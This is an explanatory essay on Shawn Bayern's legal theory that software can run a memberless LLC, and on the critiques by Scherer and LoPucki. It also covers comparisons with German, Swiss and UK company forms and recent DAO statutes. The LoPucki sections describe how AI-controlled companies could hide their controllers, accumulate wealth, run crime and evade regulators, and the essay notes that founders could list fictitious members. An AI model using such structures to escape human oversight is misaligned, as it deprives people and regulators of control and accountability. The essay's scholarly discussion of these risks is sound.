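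If the company stops paying rent, the landlord can sue it and collect from its money and machines. RULLCA requires every LLC to have an office and an agent in the state to receive legal papers, so the landlord knows where to send them. If the landlord wrongly locks the machine away, the company can sue, though the software would have to hire a lawyer. Bayern suggested in 2014 that courts could digitally sign official notices so that software could recognise genuine ones.

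The company could also use an ordinary bank account. Once software can act through an LLC, it no longer needs Bitcoin to have money, so the legal argument doesn't depend on the technology that prompted it.

If the sales forecast goes wrong and the software signs forty bad leases, the company owes rent on all of them, assuming the technique works. Ruth's departure keeps her from interfering, but it also leaves no member to correct the forecast or amend the operating agreement, unless she included a procedure for doing so.

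### Being a legal person and controlling one

Unlike Corner Snacks LLC itself, the company's software is not a legal person. Bayern accepts the usual American rule that a program is only an instrument of whoever uses it. A robot cannot hold title to a house, but an LLC can, and a robot's decisions can determine what the LLC does. Bayern describes software in this position as "inhabiting" the company.

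The difference hardly matters to the landlord at the train station, who has a signed lease and can sue the tenant. It matters more to legislators, who don't have to decide whether software deserves rights because they gave those rights to LLCs long ago. They can still regulate the company like any other LLC, and the state can still ask a court to dissolve it.

Bayern uses "legal person" in a deliberately narrow sense that covers only basic dealings in private law. He leaves aside whether companies have constitutional rights such as free speech. He observes that legal persons already differ in what they can do, since two companies can merge but cannot marry, and the reverse is true of two people.

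An LLC protects its members from the company's debts, but not from liability for their own negligence. A programmer who carelessly releases dangerous drone software could have to pay for the injuries it causes, even after putting the software inside an LLC. Bayern saw that this gives a selfish programmer little reason to form an LLC. He suggested that future LLC laws might treat such harm as the company's responsibility, to encourage programmers to form one.

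The technique doesn't depend on the software's intelligence, because an LLC gets its legal powers from statute and the software gets its role from the operating agreement. In a 1992 article that Bayern cites, Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. Solum thought the first question should be whether the AI was competent to do the job. With an LLC, a court can recognise the company's contracts without assessing the software's competence. The court needs to know what the software decided and whether the operating agreement makes that decision binding.

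Bayern regards this as an advantage, since philosophers and scientists still disagree about how to measure intelligence and what consciousness requires. The technique would work for a simple program, a highly intelligent one or even an animal, as long as someone could verify the result. If Ruth's operating agreement required the company to sign a lease whenever her dog sat on a particular mat, and a camera recorded the dog, the lease would be just as valid on this view.

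The software's intelligence still affects how well the company does. An LLC that ignores a lawsuit can lose automatically, even if the claim is weak. Bayern thinks the software could follow a fixed procedure for hiring a lawyer, or the founder could hire one in advance whose only power is to defend the company against lawsuits.

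## How have other scholars answered him, and where has his work gone since?

Bayern's two main critics disagree about whether his technique works. Matthew Scherer, who has written on AI regulation, thinks courts would not let an LLC continue without members. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepts that the technique works but thinks it is dangerous.

### Scherer's reading of the statutes

Scherer made his case in blog posts in 2017 and in a *Nevada Law Journal* article in 2019. He starts from the definition of an LLC, which in New York's statute is "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", and concludes that a company with no members is no longer an LLC.

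Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that the definition cannot settle the question. It applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the statute lets an LLC exist for 180 days, or some other agreed period, after its last member leaves. If Scherer were right, an LLC could not last a day without members, and that section would be pointless.

Scherer also argues that RULLCA, the model law behind many state statutes, recognises only LLCs run by members or managers. But RULLCA defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so a company with neither members nor managers oddly counts as member-managed. Bayern has the better argument here, though it shows only that the definition does not settle whether members or managers must run an LLC.

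He also points to "shelf LLCs," which lawyers form without members and keep until a client needs one. RULLCA allows this, and Virginia's statute sets no default limit on how long such a company can go without members. So American law does allow a company to exist without members. But a shelf company is usually meant for a future owner, and Bayern accepts that this is different from running a business with no owner expected.

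His best evidence concerns RULLCA's 90-day rule. Bayern had conceded in 2014 that the rule's absence from the list of fixed rules might be a mistake. But as he notes in the 2019 essay, the official comment on the 2013 revision describes all the grounds for dissolution as default rules, except those involving a court or the state, which makes a mistake unlikely. A founder in a RULLCA state therefore has a good textual argument for removing the time limit.

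In any case, dissolution would not end the company at once. Scherer relied on a 1934 New York decision that a dissolved corporation is extinct and cannot sue, but the state's highest court reversed that decision the next year. Under modern statutes, a dissolved LLC can still sue and sell its property while winding up its affairs, a process that may take years and that software could also direct.

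This only partly helps a founder who wants the business to last. Bayern and colleagues asked in 2017 how far a company in this phase could make new contracts, but did not settle the question. Corner Snacks LLC, the invented vending-machine company, could presumably collect what it is owed and sell its machines, but might not be able to rent another site.

### Is the result too absurd for a court to accept?

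Bayern thinks a simpler objection lies behind Scherer's reading of the statutes, namely that the idea is too strange for courts to tolerate. Judges sometimes reject the literal meaning of a statute because it produces an absurd result. As a critic of formalism, Bayern can hardly insist on the letter of the law, and he says he would gladly abandon a literal reading that led to bad results. He asks instead what a court would achieve by intervening.

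Suppose a robot controls an LLC, and the LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company and sue. If the court declares the LLC dissolved, it must decide what happens to the house. The seller has no good claim to get it back and also keep the price. The neighbours may dislike living beside a robot, but it is hard to name a right of theirs that the company has violated. An LLC that runs an online service may have completed millions of transactions before anyone objects.

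The example works well against neighbours, who have little at stake. Someone with a claim to the company's money, such as a founder's heir, would be a more serious challenger. The heir might argue that the founder never validly left and that the company now belongs to the heirs, which would give a court a practical reason to decide whether the LLC could exist without members.

Bayern was predicting what courts would do, and his essay cites no ruling on a memberless LLC run by software. He returned to the absurdity objection in *Autonomous Organizations* (2021).

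### Members without power

Bayern also offers ways to get nearly the same result without an empty company, such as the pair of LLCs in which each is the other's only member. Scherer wrote that he saw no provisions "that would obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup", and Bayern takes this as agreement that it would work in practice.

Another approach is to keep human members but make it almost impossible for them to do anything. Bayern borrows the term "vetogates" from political science, where it means the points at which opponents can block a bill. An operating agreement can create similar obstacles inside a company.

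In his most elaborate example, a founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members of an LLC. The operating agreement puts software in charge and requires 990 of them to approve any new business decision or change to the agreement. The founder then pays 20 of the members to promise to vote against everything. At most 980 votes remain, so no proposal can pass while those 20 keep their promise.

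A founder would not normally need so many people. Four supporters of the project could remain as members, require a unanimous vote to override the software, and sign separate contracts promising not to interfere. RULLCA even lets a single-member company make its operating agreement very hard to amend.

Members can still ask a court to dissolve a deadlocked company. Bayern expects such requests to fail in most cases, because judges are reluctant to destroy a working business. A New York appeals court has held that deadlock justifies dissolution only if the company can no longer achieve its purpose under its operating agreement. Software that keeps trading while the members disagree would help the company avoid dissolution under that rule.

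Fraud and oppression are harder to plan around, because RULLCA makes the members' right to seek dissolution on those grounds a fixed rule. A court might also refuse to enforce a separate contract that tried to remove that right. The members therefore keep a little power, whatever the founder intends. A court could reject the zero-member LLC and still leave these arrangements alone, so software might be able to run a company even if Scherer is right about the statutes.

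Bayern adds that some founders might break the rules. Operating agreements are usually private, and a founder could name a member who does not exist. In his view, "we probably could not stop algorithms from engaging in basic legal relationships". This has little bearing on whether the technique is lawful. It also supports LoPucki's argument, since he is worried because governments do not know who controls the companies they register.

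### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) argues that legal entities with no human controllers "greatly exacerbate" the threat from AI. LoPucki takes that threat seriously partly because of a survey of 170 AI experts, 31% of whom expected human-level AI to turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. LoPucki identifies company law as one way such a system could gain power in practice.

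A company gives software an identity. Other businesses see an ordinary company name on a contract and have no reason to ask whether a person controls the company. The software can then trade, build up wealth and form more companies while its customers and suppliers believe they are dealing with people.

LoPucki expects these companies to do best in crime, where they have the greatest advantage over human competitors. Software cannot be arrested or deterred by prison, and it can copy itself or sacrifice one copy to protect another. One of LoPucki's examples is a program that matches hired killers with customers and launders its fees through layers of anonymous companies.

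Governments would struggle to respond, for reasons that predate AI. Most American states register companies without finding out who controls them. A company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another, so companies without human controllers could avoid one state's ban by registering elsewhere. States also compete for registration fees, and LoPucki thinks this competition leads towards no meaningful regulation.

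Bayern had presented the same freedom to choose a state as an advantage, because a founder needs only one state to accept the technique. The two largely agree about how the system works but disagree about whether it is desirable.

LoPucki also expects software to gain a company's constitutional rights, including the rights to speak freely and to spend on political campaigns, whereas Bayern limits his claim to basic private-law powers such as owning property. Bayern and colleagues treat the constitutional question as unsettled. A court might hold that a company has such rights only because people act through it, in which case a company with no people would have none. Or it might protect the company's property but not its speech about elections.

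### Bayern's answer on danger

LoPucki wrote that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the premises of Bayern's argument. In 2019, Bayern called this reaction "honest horror" and left discussion of the benefits and dangers for "another time", because that essay was about what the statutes allow.

Some of Bayern's replies to Scherer apply here too. The state keeps its usual powers over a company run by software. People already use ordinary LLCs to hide who owns expensive property, and nobody concludes that LLCs are absurd. He would have the law address the harm a company does rather than whether it has members.

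This answer is reasonable for a company that trades openly, but much weaker for one that hides, because the state cannot dissolve a company for wrongdoing it cannot trace to it. Human criminals already use anonymous companies, however, so LoPucki's case depends on how much difference it makes to remove the last human, whom the police could arrest or persuade to testify. That loss matters, but a ban on memberless LLCs would not prevent it if a criminal could invent a member. Rules requiring companies to prove who controls them would address LoPucki's concern more directly.

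In *Autonomous Organizations*, Bayern argues that companies run by software are "not as scary" as they might sound. The book also covers bias in algorithms and the alienation of workers. When Bayern discussed the book with his publisher, he presented the proposal as a way to connect software to the legal system, at a time when many people imagined that blockchains (shared records like Bitcoin's) operated entirely outside the law.

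Bayern had also questioned whether the law could distinguish acceptable companies from unacceptable ones. Large businesses already run on procedures that no single employee controls, and he suggests that they "may simply be a quaint form of artificial intelligence". LoPucki could make the obvious reply that people carry out a conventional company's procedures, and any of them can refuse an order or report a crime.

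The 2017 paper by Bayern and colleagues raises the less dramatic problem that a programmer could become the only person with real influence over a company with no members. Because no members would be left to adapt the company to new circumstances, the software running it might hire a programmer to update the code. Company law imposes duties on directors and managers but hardly addresses programmers.

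### Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

LoPucki claims that software can lawfully have exclusive control of most types of company in most countries. Bayern and five European co-authors give some reason to doubt this. They compared American LLCs with business forms in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and found none as flexible as the LLC.

| Legal form | Can it exist without members? | Which people does it still need? |
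|---|---|---|
| German limited company (GmbH) | Probably only until dissolution | A human director |
| Swiss stock corporation or LLC | No | At least one human director or managing officer |
| Swiss foundation | Yes, it never has members | At least three human trustees |
| UK limited liability partnership (LLP) | Perhaps for a time | None to make decisions, but members must sign accounts |

German lawyers have debated the "Kein-Mann-GmbH", or no-person company, since 1915. A GmbH can lose its only member if it acquires all its own shares, for example by inheriting them when the owner dies. Most scholars accept such a company only for a transitional period before dissolution, though some think it could last indefinitely and others consider it illegal. One of the main objections is that a company without members has nobody to make decisions. As the paper points out, software could fill that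 gap, which makes the debate newly relevant, although a GmbH's directors must still be human.

Daniel Häusermann, one of the co-authors, developed the Swiss analysis further in a 2016 working paper. A Swiss company can let software run its business, but its human directors may be liable for the software's decisions as if they had made them. A shareholder could promise to cover a director's losses, so someone might be willing to serve.

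The Swiss foundation looks more promising at first because it holds property for a purpose and never has members. A founder could set one up to run a digital archive for the public, but a foundation that ran software only for the software's own sake might be invalid because it would benefit nobody. The human trustees also risk liability, and a government authority permanently supervises the foundation.

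In the United Kingdom, a company needs at least one human director, so the paper considers the limited liability partnership (LLP) instead. An LLP needs two members, but both can be companies, and they could agree to treat the software's decisions as the partnership's own. If the members were UK companies, each would still need a human director.

In a bolder version, both members leave at the same moment. UK law makes a member personally liable for letting an LLP run for more than six months with fewer than two members, but here no member would be left to hold liable. The law also doesn't dissolve the LLP automatically. The LLP would still be fragile, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually remove it from the register because nobody would be there to sign its accounts. The co-authors knew of no litigation over either arrangement in 2017.

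An American LLC might do business in these countries instead, but Bayern and colleagues were unsure how far foreign legal systems would tolerate such an unusual company.

### Vermont, Wyoming and blockchain organisations

Some American states, by contrast, have passed laws for organisations that rely on software. Bayern cites a Vermont statute that lets a new kind of company run itself "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". He takes this as evidence that American policy is becoming more welcoming to software.

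The statute makes it harder to call control by software absurd, but it is much less useful as a safe harbour, meaning a rule that protects anyone who meets its conditions. The passage Bayern quotes covers how a company makes decisions and does not address whether it can exist without members, which is the point Scherer disputes. The statute also covers only blockchain technology, so it would not help Corner Snacks LLC if its software ran on an ordinary server. An opponent of Bayern could even ask why Vermont needed a special law if ordinary LLCs already allowed this.

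Wyoming and Tennessee have created special forms too, mainly for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). In a DAO, people who hold digital tokens vote on proposals, and programs on a blockchain carry out the results automatically. Werbach, Micheler and Kremer, who edited *Foundations of Decentralized Organizations*, explain that courts have treated some DAOs as partnerships. A DAO's members can then be personally liable for all its debts.

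Nina Raiser argues in the same volume that the new state forms help to prevent courts from treating an organisation's participants as partners. That risk arises when an organisation has many participants, but a zero-member LLC has nobody left for a court to call a partner. The Wyoming form may therefore help DAOs, but it does little to address Bayern's hardest question.

Bayern contributed a chapter that opposes special legal forms. According to Werbach and colleagues, he argues that the law should not favour particular technologies and that existing forms such as the LLC are adaptable enough. This fits his earlier work on ordinary LLCs. His argument is persuasive for people willing to register a company, because an ordinary LLC already protects its members from its debts. Raiser's argument is stronger for a DAO whose token holders change constantly and do not fit easily into ordinary LLC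 membership.

### Later writing on AI

Much of Bayern's work since 2017 appears in handbooks on law and AI. In 2022 he wrote in the legal journal *Green Bag* about his experiments with a language model, a program trained to predict text. The next year he spoke about AI and the courts to a judicial council at the Florida Supreme Court.

In *False agency in artificial intelligence*, Bayern (2025) distinguishes language models from the chatbots that companies build with them, and argues that thinking of either as an agent is not useful. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person and under that person's control, such as an employee who signs contracts for a company. Bayern concludes that current systems pose little challenge to the traditional law of agency.

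This position is compatible with Bayern's view that software can run a company. In a zero-member LLC, the operating agreement gives the software's decisions their legal effect, so the software does not have to be an agent.

Bayern has continued to write about software and legal personhood. In November 2025 he presented a paper, "Legal Personhood and Legal Interfaces", at a workshop in Rome. In July 2026, Florida State University College of Law announced his article "Autonomous Organizations and the Decline of Anthropocentric Law" in the journal *Laws* (*Professor Shawn Bayern*, 2026). "Anthropocentric" means centred on human beings. In August 2026, Bayern still listed a chapter, "Superintelligence and Private Law Reasoning", as forthcoming.
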